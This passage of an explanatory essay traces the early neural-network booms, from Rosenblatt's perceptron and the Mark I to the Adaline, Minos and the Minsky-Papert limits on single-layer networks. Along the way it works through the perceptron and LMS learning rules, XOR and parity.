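# The neural-network booms of 1958 and 1986: why both stalled, and whether deep learning could stall too

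## Neural networks and their two early booms

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Engineers give the network examples, and a procedure adjusts the connections until the outputs are correct, so nobody writes out the steps for doing the task. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh notes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that most of what companies now sell as artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. Yet the idea is about as old as the electronic computer.

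Neural networks had two early booms, and both stalled. The first followed the perceptron, a learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. The second followed a 1986 paper on backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. According to Haigh, computer scientists in the late 1970s regarded neural networks as a discredited relic, and after a flurry of interest in the 1980s and 1990s they stayed marginal until the 2010s. The same family of methods, now called deep learning, underlies the strongest AI systems.

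### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is made of units, which are simplified neurons. Warren McCulloch, a neuroscientist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, gave the unit its classic form in 1943, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics (*Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024). The unit receives signals of 0 or 1 from other units, multiplies each signal by a number called the weight of that connection, and adds up the products. It sends out a 1 if the total is greater than a set threshold, and a 0 otherwise. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ.

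Take a unit that receives three neighbouring dots from a scanned page, with 1 standing for ink and 0 for blank paper. Let its weights be 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5, and its threshold 0.8. The pattern ink, blank, ink gives

0.6 × 1 + (−0.4) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1,

which is above 0.8, so the output is 1. Three inked dots in a row give 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the output is 0. None of the other six patterns reaches 0.8 either. This unit therefore detects a gap between two strokes and nothing else.

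Suppose the middle weight had started at −0.1. Three inked dots would add up to 1.0, and the unit would wrongly signal a gap. Lowering the weight to −0.4 fixes the mistake without affecting the correct answer for ink, blank, ink, because the middle input there is 0. A neural network learns through this kind of change to its weights. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how researchers pick a representative sample of inputs with their correct outputs, then run an algorithm that changes the weights whenever the network gets one wrong.

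A single unit can do little, so designers arrange units in layers. In a feedforward network, signals run one way, from an input layer to an output layer, sometimes through hidden layers in between. (A recurrent network also has connections that feed signals back.) The examples specify the correct output for the output units but not for the hidden units, so when the network makes an error, it is hard to tell how much each weight contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it has shaped much of the field's history.

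### The rival programme

Connectionism is the programme of explaining or building intelligence with such networks. For most of the twentieth century it was a weaker programme than symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as explicit statements and rules, and a program manipulates those symbols by logic. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the leaders of symbolic AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, believed that enough structured facts and premises would produce broad intelligence.

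Symbolic programs and neural networks differ most plainly in how their errors are repaired. Mycin, a symbolic program for diagnosing blood infections, was an expert system, meaning a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules taken from interviews with specialists. Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that when such a system made a mistake, an engineer traced the chain of rules behind it, went back to the expert and rewrote the faulty rule. A neural network has no such rule to find because its knowledge is dispersed over its connection weights, whereas a symbolic program holds its knowledge explicitly, as Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides. Dispersed knowledge makes a network hard to inspect, but it also makes networks attractive for jobs such as recognising speech or handwriting, which people do well without being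 able to state the rules they follow.

The two camps also competed for money from the same few funders. Olazaran cites an estimate that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. By the early 1980s the symbolic camp had won so completely that the leading AI textbooks left neural networks out. In one of them, published in 1983, Elaine Rich wrote only two sentences about learning programs that start from a random network, saying that none had succeeded.

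### From 1943 to 2012

*Deep learning*, a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, divides the history of neural networks into three waves: cybernetics from the 1940s to the 1960s, connectionism in the 1980s and 1990s, and deep learning from about 2006. This summary of the waves comes from *Deep Learning in Science* (2020). Most of the dates below come from the Nobel Committee, the 1987 attendance figure from Olazaran, and the 2012 error rates from IEEE Spectrum.

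- **1943:** McCulloch and Pitts publish their model of the neuron.
- **1949:** The psychologist Donald Hebb proposes that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are repeatedly active together.
- **1957–58:** Rosenblatt proposes the perceptron, publishes it, and sees it make the newspapers as a machine that will think.
- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks cannot do, and funding dries up.
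- **1982:** The physicist John Hopfield describes a recurrent network that works as a memory, completing damaged patterns.
- **1986:** David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams show that backpropagation can train hidden layers.
- **1987:** The first big neural-network conference draws 1,500 people to San Diego.
- **Mid-1990s:** American banks start using a neural network to read handwritten digits on cheques.
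- **2006:** Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh train a deep network by preparing its layers one at a time.
- **2012:** AlexNet, a deep network from Hinton's group, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest with 15% errors against 26% for the runner-up.

### What counts as a stall

"Stall" here means a period of years in which researchers leave the field, funding shrinks or results stop improving. These don't always happen together.

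People are the easiest to count, though nobody counted them well in the 1960s. Minsky and Papert recalled that perhaps as many as a hundred groups had once experimented with Rosenblatt's model, but this was only the impression of two critics of the work. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reproduces their remark. The second boom left better records. Rappa and Debackere traced the research community through a database of 2,740 abstracts in *The emergence of a new technology* (1989). Olazaran reports their finding that it grew from 200 members to 1,200 around 1986–88, and the same passage gives a growth rate of 60% for those years. At 60% a year, growing sixfold takes nearly four years, so the figure of 200 probably dates from before 1986. Meeting attendance confirms the surge. The American Institute of Physics held a neural-network meeting for 60 people in 1985 and one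 for 160 in 1986, and in 1988 the successor to the San Diego conference drew 2,200.

Funding can stop for reasons separate from the research itself, especially when one agency provides most of it. According to DARPA's own 1988 study of the field, the agency had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert's criticism, in favour of symbolic work that looked more promising. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme worth $390 million. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, a little under a third of the proposed yearly rate. Even that was a remarkable change for people who had lived through the 1970s.

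Results are the hardest of the three to judge, because a method may advance in one area and make no progress in another. The bank-cheque reader was a commercial success, but in the same decade, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics, many researchers thought training networks with many densely connected layers was out of reach. Enthusiasm can also run well ahead of results. When DARPA announced its programme in 1988, the agency's deputy director of research called the programme a gamble. Small networks performed modestly on small problems, and the hope was that large networks would perform well on large ones. The deputy director admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support that hope.

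A false start is a boom that stalls even though methods of the same family later succeed. People can identify one only in hindsight. When Rich dismissed random networks in 1983, the perceptron looked like a dead end, and that was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence published by then.

### Out of step with the AI winters

Popular histories describe AI as a whole going through two "AI winters", usually dated 1974–80 and 1987–93. Writers often fold the neural-network stalls into these winters. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, for example, says that disappointment with the perceptron helped bring on a first AI winter that lasted until the 1980s. But the dates fit the neural-network stalls poorly, and the second winter mostly overlaps with the second neural-network boom.

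During the 1970s, neural networks were out of favour, while symbolic AI, and the field as a whole, grew. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh supports this with membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, though those five years are supposed to be the depth of the winter. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh allows that the handful of elite laboratories may have suffered. Even there, the damage looks limited at first. The National Research Council found in *Funding a Revolution* (1999) that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much as the agency tightened its management after 1969, though it began asking for more reports and more tangible results. After 1973,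 DARPA did shift funds away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute.

In the late 1980s neural networks came into favour and symbolic AI fell out of it. Expert systems had become an industry, with start-ups, corporate AI departments and expensive computers built to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of symbolic AI. Then ordinary engineering workstations undercut the Lisp machines, and that market collapsed. Customers also found that expert systems, though meant to replace experts, needed experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, which owned the most famous expert system, had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999.

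In 1987, the second neural-network boom was growing just as the expert-systems bubble burst. In June, 1,500 people came to San Diego for the neural-network conference, and in October DARPA opened its neural-network study. At the end of the year, DARPA gave up its flagship symbolic-era project, a self-driving military vehicle.

The mismatch was only partial. Federal spending on AI research was still rising, from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988 by the National Research Council's figures, so the winter reached companies before it reached university laboratories. The fortunes of the two programmes were also linked. A journalist at *EE Times*, quoted by Olazaran, attributed DARPA's small neural-network budget to caution after the agency had spent $500 million on AI over ten years. The two slumps later overlapped, and by the 1990s, according to IEEE Spectrum, neither approach was academically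 fashionable. But Haigh, who studied computer science at Manchester at the time, remembers neural networks as new and exciting in the middle of that decade. His memory of one department and the magazine's one-line summary are both thin evidence, and they may differ partly because they refer to different years.

The two programmes are easier to follow when counted separately. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, gathered 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones and tracked the ratio between the numbers of cited works in each group over time. Learning about neural networks from past failures requires this kind of separation, because an AI winter that was mostly a crash in rule-based software is poor evidence about systems that learn from examples.

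### Two questions about the record

The units in the networks of 2012 still added up weighted inputs, as Rosenblatt's had, and training still meant adjusting the weights on examples. The possible explanations for why these networks succeeded where earlier ones had stalled are better training algorithms, faster computers and larger collections of data. It matters a good deal which of these held the field back in 1969 and in the 1990s.

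The other question is how likely a third stall is, given that neural networks have boomed three times and stalled twice. One way to estimate this is to ignore the details of the present case and look at how often similar cases ended in a stall. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, and they call the set of past cases a reference class. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are included.

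In the late 1980s Tomaso Poggio, a leading researcher in machine vision, seemed to judge connectionism by what had happened to earlier fads. He joked that a virus infected brain scientists every twenty years with uncritical enthusiasm for a new idea: Gestalt psychology in the 1920s, cybernetics in the 1940s, perceptrons in the 1960s and now connectionism. He said in 1988 that once the hype was gone, there was a good possibility that neural networks would "go the way of perceptrons". Three years later, Olazaran predicted that this time the controversy would not end with either side's rejection. Poggio's forecast looked better for the next two decades, and the stall he predicted did come, but since 2012 his forecast has looked like a mistake.

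## How the perceptron learned, and what was claimed for it

Rosenblatt came to neural networks from psychology, with a question about memory. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) argued that the brain may keep no images of what it has seen. On this account, learning changes the connections between cells, and a familiar sight then sets off the right response along the new pathways, with no search. Many other theorists supposed that the brain stores coded images and recognises a new sight by comparing it with them. Rosenblatt also assumed that the brain's wiring is largely random at birth.

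The perceptron was a family of models built on these assumptions. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that people took "perceptron" for the name of one machine, when it was a general term like "neutron" or "electron".

### The Mark I

The best-known perceptron was the Mark I, a room-sized machine that the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo built under a Navy contract. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) divides it into sensory, association and response units, and signals passed through them in that order.

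The sensory units were 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid behind a camera lens, each either on or off. They fed 512 association units. Each association unit took signals from up to 40 photocells, through wires that ran effectively at random. Some wires counted as +1 and others as −1, and the unit switched on when the total reached a threshold, which the operator could set at any whole number from 1 to 7. Learning did not change this stage, so each association unit remained a crude detector for some arbitrary pattern of dots.

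Learning took place in the connections between the association units and the eight response units. A small electric motor set the strength of each association unit's outgoing signal by turning a potentiometer, a variable resistor like the volume knob on a radio. These strengths were the adjustable weights and the machine's whole memory. Erasing them took two rounds of about ten minutes each, and the operator knew a round was over when the motors fell silent.

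Operators could train the Mark I in three ways. In forced learning, they set the correct response for each picture, and the machine strengthened the weights for that response. In error correction, the machine responded first, and its weights changed only if the response was wrong. In spontaneous learning, operators supplied no answers. The machine reinforced whatever response it had just given, and so sorted the pictures into its own classes.

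### The demonstration of July 1958

Reporters first saw a perceptron learn on 7 July 1958, at the US Weather Bureau in Washington. The demonstration ran on a five-ton IBM 704 computer rather than the Mark I, and simulated the hardware Rosenblatt had in mind, as Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* explains. The computer received cards with a mark on the left or on the right, and after about 50 trials it could tell the two kinds apart. The Mark I had its own press day almost two years later, on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's archive listing *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*.

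Popular accounts often merge the two events. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, for example, links a New York Times headline of 13 July 1958 to the Mark I and its 400 sensors. The difference matters for judging the publicity, because the reporters of 1958 had watched a program solve an easy problem. Marks on the left of a card fall on different sensors from marks on the right, so a network only has to learn which sensors go with which answer, without any concept of "left".

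### The learning rule

Error correction is the procedure that people now call the perceptron rule. Take one response unit. Let xᵢ be 1 if association unit i is on and 0 if it is off, let o be the response unit's output, and let t be the correct output. After each example, every weight changes as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − o)xᵢ

Here η is a fixed step size. If the output is right, t − o is 0 and nothing changes. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, every weight from an active association unit goes up by η. If it gave 1 and should have given 0, those weights go down by η. Weights from inactive units stay the same, since they didn't affect the output.

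The unit can learn its threshold in the same way. It gets one more input, which is always 1 and has weight b. The unit now outputs 1 when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is above 0, which is equivalent to a threshold of −b on the weighted sum of the other inputs.

A small example is learning the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when both of its two inputs are 1. The perceptron starts with b, w₁ and w₂ at 0 and η at 1, then cycles through the four inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The table lists every mistake and the weights after its correction.

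| Pass | Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum | Output | Correct output | New b, w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (1,1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1, 2, 1 |
| 4 | (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1, 2, 2 |
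| 5 | (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2, 2, 1 |

On the sixth pass the sums are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Only the last is above 0, so all four outputs are correct and learning stops. The unit ends with weights of 2 and 1 and a threshold of 2. Each correction takes account of only one example and often makes the answer to another wrong, so it is not obvious that the procedure should ever finish.

### The convergence theorem

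Rosenblatt guessed that error correction would always find weights that worked, if such weights existed. Marvin Minsky, later one of the perceptron's main critics, told The New Yorker in 1981 that he hadn't believed this at first and tremendously admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. The guess was right, and the result is called the perceptron convergence theorem. If some setting of the weights gives the correct output for every example, error correction will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. It will do so from any starting weights and with the examples in any order, as long as each example keeps coming back. Rosenblatt admitted that his original proof was not rigorous and credited colleagues with much of the repair.

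The mathematician Albert Novikoff published a short proof in 1962 that also limits the number of mistakes. Starting from zero weights, a perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² of them. R is the length of the longest input vector, and γ, the margin, is the distance between the best possible boundary and the example nearest to it.

The proof tracks how two quantities change as the number of corrections grows. Take η = 1, and reverse the sign of every input whose correct output is 0, so that each correction adds an input to the weight vector. Let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the ideal weights.

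- Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of u. After k corrections the weight vector is therefore at least kγ long.
- A correction happens only when the weights and the input point at right angles or further apart. Adding the input can then raise the squared length of the weight vector by at most R², so after k corrections the vector is at most R√k long.

Both can hold only if kγ ≤ R√k, which means k ≤ (R/γ)². For the AND example, with the constant input included, R is √3 and the best margin is 1/√17. The limit is 3 × 17 = 51 mistakes, and the run above made 10.

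In modern terms, a solution exists only if the two classes are linearly separable in the signals that reach the response unit. Two inputs wired straight to a response unit can't produce exclusive-or (XOR), for instance, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Rosenblatt proved that with enough association units a perceptron can represent any classification, but his proof gives every possible picture its own association unit. The Mark I, with 400 photocells, would need 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, a number with 121 digits. Rosenblatt called the construction uneconomical and of little practical interest. He also proved that once there are more pictures than association units, some classifications have no solution, and that the chance that a randomly chosen classification has one falls towards zero as pictures are added.

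When no solution exists, the corrections never stop, and an operator can't easily tell whether a problem is unsolvable or just slow. Even a solvable problem can take a very long time. The limit on mistakes is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the limit, and nobody knows the margin before finding a boundary. The theorem also guarantees nothing about pictures outside the training set.

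### Headlines and papers

On 8 July 1958, the day after the demonstration, the New York Times reported that the Navy had shown the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy also predicted that the perceptron would identify its surroundings without human training or control. A Tulsa newspaper compared the machine to Frankenstein's monster.

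Rosenblatt later blamed the hostility among scientists partly on the press, which he said had fallen to its task like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He also said that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, and that his critics took the perceptron for an invention in pattern recognition when he meant it as a model of the brain. In a popular article, he compared the understanding of the brain at that time to physics before Newton, which suggests he did not think he was about to build a conscious machine.

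Rosenblatt made some of the bold claims himself. According to the same New York Times article, he said that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that perceptrons might be sent to explore the planets. His 1958 paper presents the theory as the first completed bridge between the physics of the nervous system and the psychology of learning.

That paper reached the journal in April, more than two months before the demonstration, and it already describes a serious limit. The perceptron could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right. "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard, because the answer depends on a relation between two things. Rosenblatt likened the perceptron to patients with brain damage who manage concrete tasks but not abstract ones, and concluded that a system more advanced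 in principle was needed. He knew this when he stood in front of the reporters, so he was in a good position to correct the Navy, which made the wildest predictions.

### Sorting by overlap

A more basic weakness concerned shape itself. Rosenblatt states that a simple perceptron groups pictures by the areas they have in common, and not by their outlines. The reason lies in the learning rule. A correction changes only the weights of the association units that are on at the time, so training on one picture affects the response to another only through the association units that both switch on. Rosenblatt built his later theory on this quantity. If gᵢⱼ is the proportion of association units that respond to both picture i and picture j, and cⱼ is the net correction made so far on picture j, then the signal that picture i sends to the response unit is proportional to

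gᵢ₁c₁ + gᵢ₂c₂ + … + gᵢₙcₙ

Two squares in nearly the same place light up mostly the same photocells, so they activate many of the same association units. If one square is on the left and an identical one is on the right, they have no photocells in common and share association units only by chance. Rosenblatt therefore wrote that the simplest perceptrons had no capacity for "pure generalization", by which he meant applying a learned response to a similar shape that touches none of the same photocells. They were roughly recognising the same picture again, rather than recognising similar shapes. To sort circles from triangles anywhere in view, an operator had to train the machine with circles and triangles all over the view.

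Tests on the Mark I bear this out. Albert Murray, an engineer at the laboratory that built it, wanted to know whether such machines could help search aerial photographs. He trained the machine to respond to the letter X, then showed it ten examples each of X and nine other letters (Murray 1961, *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*). It responded to every X, but also to 59% of the examples of other letters. These included all ten Os but only one of the ten Ks, even though a K looks far more like an X to a person than an O does.

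The machine did better with simple figures. When circles, squares, triangles and patches of lines and dots replaced the other letters, false alarms fell to 17%, and combining the responses from four positions of each picture cut them to 3% in a smaller test. It also picked out a ship's silhouette against a cluttered background in 20 of 24 trials, and an aircraft in its protective enclosure in 11 of 12. Murray had made these tasks easier, however. The 20-by-20 grid would have turned real photographs into a jumble of black spots, so he traced the objects and filled in the outlines. He also kept the ship upright. The results show that the machine could recognise tidy shapes, which was a real achievement for 1961 but far less than the headlines had claimed.

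### Fifteen open problems

By 1962, Rosenblatt had identified five deficiencies in the simple perceptron: it might need to be too large, it learned too slowly, it depended too much on an outside judge of its answers, it generalised poorly, and it couldn't separate a complex scene into parts. He attributed the size problem mainly to the last of these. A perceptron that must add a million digits by treating the whole sequence as one picture needs a way to represent each of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. If it could attend to one digit at a time and keep a running total, 10⁸ internal states would be enough. Without an outside judge, simple perceptrons that reinforced their own responses rarely settled on useful classes, contrary to the Navy's prediction that they would learn without human training.

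Near its end, the book lists fifteen problems for future work. Several are mathematical, such as predicting how fast a perceptron learns by error correction and how likely a given perceptron is to be able to solve a given problem. Others involve measurements on more elaborate networks, including some with extra layers or with feedback, which Rosenblatt expected to fix most of the five deficiencies. The last problem is to connect the theory with the biology of memory. He found separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations the most baffling problems. He called everything before these two on the list "mopping-up" operations, in areas where he knew some success was possible.

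The fourth item on the list was an efficient way to train the connections before the final layer. Rosenblatt thus treated the credit assignment problem as minor remaining work, which in hindsight was his largest misjudgement. He had some grounds for confidence because he already had a method, which he named "back-propagating error correction". It started from the error at the response unit and used chance to decide which association units to correct. If a unit was on and was pushing the response the wrong way, the procedure would, with some probability, adjust its incoming connections to turn it off. If a unit was off and would have helped, the procedure tried, with a lower probability, to turn it on.

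Rosenblatt proved that his procedure for sending errors backwards through the network would eventually find a solution if one existed and the final weights stayed within limits. In simulations by his colleague Carl Kesler, small networks had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Training the connections into the association units improved the results markedly when each unit had 50 of them, but made little difference when each had only four. When the connections changed too quickly, the network became unstable, because the changes kept undoing arrangements that might have worked. Backpropagation, as introduced in 1986, also sends errors backwards, but it calculates each weight's effect on the error, whereas Rosenblatt's procedure relied on guesswork.

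By this time, Rosenblatt had modest expectations for practical use. He thought the perceptrons in his book were suited to reading printed characters, recognising clearly separated spoken words and, to an extremely limited extent, recognising objects against simple backgrounds.

### Adaline and the LMS rule

Two groups in California also built learning machines in those years. At Stanford University, the electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff published a learning rule in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's first proof and, by Widrow's account, independently of it. Their machine, the size of a small suitcase, was a single trainable unit called Adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron". When neural networks later went out of favour, Widrow's group changed "neuron" to "element" in the full name.

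The perceptron rule uses only the final output, which is either right or wrong. Widrow and Hoff measured the error earlier, on the weighted sum s before the threshold turns it into an output:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − s)xᵢ

Adaline's target t is +1 or −1. Suppose the target is +1 and the sum s is 0.3. The sum is positive, so the output is correct, and the perceptron rule would change nothing. Adaline still has an error of 0.7, so its weights change to bring the sum closer to 1. The method is called least mean squares (LMS) because each step adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error (t − s)². The slope of that error with respect to wᵢ is −2(t − s)xᵢ, and the rule steps in the opposite direction, with the factor of 2 absorbed into η.

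On the AND problem, LMS with small steps settles close to weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The four sums are then −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, each 0.5 away from its target. This boundary leaves room on both sides, whereas the perceptron in the table stopped as soon as it made no mistakes, with the input (1,0) exactly on its boundary. LMS also reaches a sensible compromise when no boundary can separate the classes. But it may leave an example on the wrong side even when a perfect boundary exists, because it minimises the squared error and not the number of mistakes. The squared error changes smoothly with every weight, which a 0-or-1 output does not. This property became important later, when backpropagation grew out of a generalisation of LMS.

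Widrow's group also replaced the motors with "memistors", resistors about a centimetre long whose resistance changed as an electric current plated metal onto them or stripped it off. The group used these as weights in the Madaline, in which several Adalines received the same inputs and a fixed circuit took the majority of their outputs. If the majority was wrong, the trainer adjusted the Adaline whose sum needed the least change to flip its output, to disturb the others as little as possible. The largest version had 1,000 weights. An Adaline could learn about two random patterns per weight, and the Madaline could learn roughly the same number per weight.

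Widrow remembered taking an Adaline to Cornell and solving a small problem on it in front of Rosenblatt and his students, who then had great trouble solving it on the Mark I. He blamed the Mark I's random wiring, which he thought broke up any structure in the picture. Rosenblatt answered that the retina was wired randomly too. Widrow was a rival and told the story long after the event, but Murray's results with letters also suggest that the random wiring made shapes harder to recognise.

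### Minos

The other Californian project began with a visit from Rosenblatt. He considered the Mark I's motors and hand-wired panels intolerable for large machines, and around 1959 he was touring American laboratories looking for engineers who could make a better adjustable weight. Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain took up the problem at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in Menlo Park, and the US Army paid for the work from 1960. Brain's solution was a magnetic core with several holes, which could hold many stable levels of signal and had no moving parts.

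The SRI machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights, compared with the Mark I's 512. Its designers also dropped the random first stage. Neurophysiologists had recently found that cells early in the visual pathways of cats and frogs respond to particular local features, such as edges and moving spots, and the SRI group wanted its machine to start by detecting local features too. In the first version, 100 lenses made 100 copies of the picture, and each copy passed through a photographic mask that filtered for one feature. A photocell behind each mask measured the light and produced a signal of 1 or 0. These 100 signals went to 66 trainable units, and fixed circuits produced the output by taking a majority vote within each group of eleven units.

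In one early test, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five mistakes per pass, and then a mechanical fault in the projector ended the training. All 75 slides were in the training set, so the test didn't measure how well Minos would sort new symbols.

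## Why the first boom stalled

The Mark I, the Madaline and Minos all learned through a single layer of adjustable weights. By 1961 researchers knew that such machines could not learn certain tasks, however long they trained. They also knew that training hidden units as well would solve the problem, but nobody found a dependable way to do it. By about 1966 two of the three groups had left the field. It is still debatable whether this technical failure or better-funded rivals ended the boom.

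### One unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The smallest unlearnable task is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose that one threshold unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, could compute it. Each of the four possible inputs then puts a condition on the weights:

- (0,0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

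Adding w₁ > θ to w₂ > θ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the input (1,1) requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no training procedure can find any. When plotted, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line can separate one diagonal pair from the other, as XOR requires. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, set out the same four conditions for the reverse function, which is 1 when the inputs agree.

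Adding one hidden unit removes the difficulty. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only for (1,1). The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs directly, also with weights of 1, along with the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2.

| Input | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
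| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the weakness of single-layer machines in a 1961 review, which Olazaran quotes. The field therefore did not first learn about XOR from its critics in 1969, as the popular story has it. Hawkins warned that the share of logical functions one unit can compute shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. One unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, less than 3%. Hawkins knew that networks with several layers can compute any logical function, but added that no one had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

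The Mark I could compute XOR, since an association unit with a threshold of 2 and wires from just two photocells could serve as the hidden unit above. The serious question was how much of a picture such fixed detectors must cover before the trainable layer can classify the picture correctly.

### Order, parity and connectedness

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied this question on a simplified machine. Its fixed detectors, which correspond to Rosenblatt's association units, each respond to part of a picture, and its output unit takes a weighted vote of their responses. The theory needs some limit on the detectors, because otherwise a single detector could compute a property of the picture by itself and the vote would only pass on the result. Their main limit was on the number of points each detector could use. The order of a property is the smallest k for which a weighted vote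 among detectors that each use at most k points can compute it.

Some properties have a surprisingly low order. Take the task of recognising pictures with exactly M black points. Give every single black point a weight of 2M − 1 and every pair of black points a weight of −2. If the picture has n black points, the vote comes to

(2M − 1)n − n(n − 1) = M² − (n − M)²,

which reaches M² only when n = M. The property therefore needs only pairs of points, and has order 2. Convexity has an order of at most 3. For each pair of points, one detector fires if both are black and the point midway between them is white, and a figure is convex if no detector fires. As Minsky and Papert warned, though, such schemes need very large numbers of detectors and cope badly with noise.

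Parity, the question of whether the number of black points is odd, is at the other extreme. With two points, it is the same as XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity equals N, the number of points in the whole grid, which is the highest order possible. Their proof starts by supposing that detectors seeing at most k points are enough.

1. Any such detector is equivalent to a weighted combination of simpler ones, each of which fires when every point in a particular set of at most k points is black.
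2. Shuffling the points does not change the parity. If some weights work, they still work after any shuffle, and so does the average over all shuffles. In that average, all detectors for sets of the same size have the same weight.
3. If n points are black, the number of firing detectors of size j is the number of ways to choose j points out of n. This is a polynomial in n of degree j, so the whole vote is a polynomial in n of degree k or less.
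4. The vote must be below the threshold for 0 black points, above it for 1, below it for 2, and so on up to N. It crosses the threshold N times, but a polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times. So k is at least N.

In the Mark I, at least one association unit would have to be connected to all 400 photocells, ten times the machine's limit for a single unit.

The weights also grow quickly. The simple detectors give the right parity if single points have a weight of 1, pairs −2, triples 4, and so on, doubling in size and alternating in sign. The −2 in the XOR network belongs to this series. With 20 points, the largest weight is about half a million times the smallest. Minsky and Papert proved that weights for these detectors must grow in roughly this way. They concluded in their book that for more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device, such as the Mark I's motor-driven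 potentiometers, could store the whole range.

This makes the convergence theorem much less reassuring. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a machine with a finite number of settings could find a solution by trying them all in turn. A guarantee of eventual success is therefore of little use without some guarantee about speed. On parity, training time grows at least exponentially with the number of points.

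Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, has no fixed order. In a grid of black stripes separated by white ones, the figure is connected only if at least one black point bridges each white stripe. Minsky and Papert proved that checking m white stripes for bridges takes detectors that see at least m points, provided the stripes are long enough. A larger grid has room for more stripes, so the order grows without limit. For a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges are joined, they found that detectors would have to see many hundreds of points each.

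Minsky and Papert also tried limiting each detector to a small patch, within which it could use any number of points. One example figure has three long horizontal lines, one above another. A short upright at the left end joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and another upright does the same at the right end. The figure is in one piece if the uprights go to different lines, but if both go to the same line, the remaining line is cut off.

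Start with both uprights at the top, and call the vote s. Moving the left upright to the bottom changes the vote by some amount a. Moving the right one changes it by b. No detector can see both ends, so moving both changes the vote by exactly a + b. A correct machine needs

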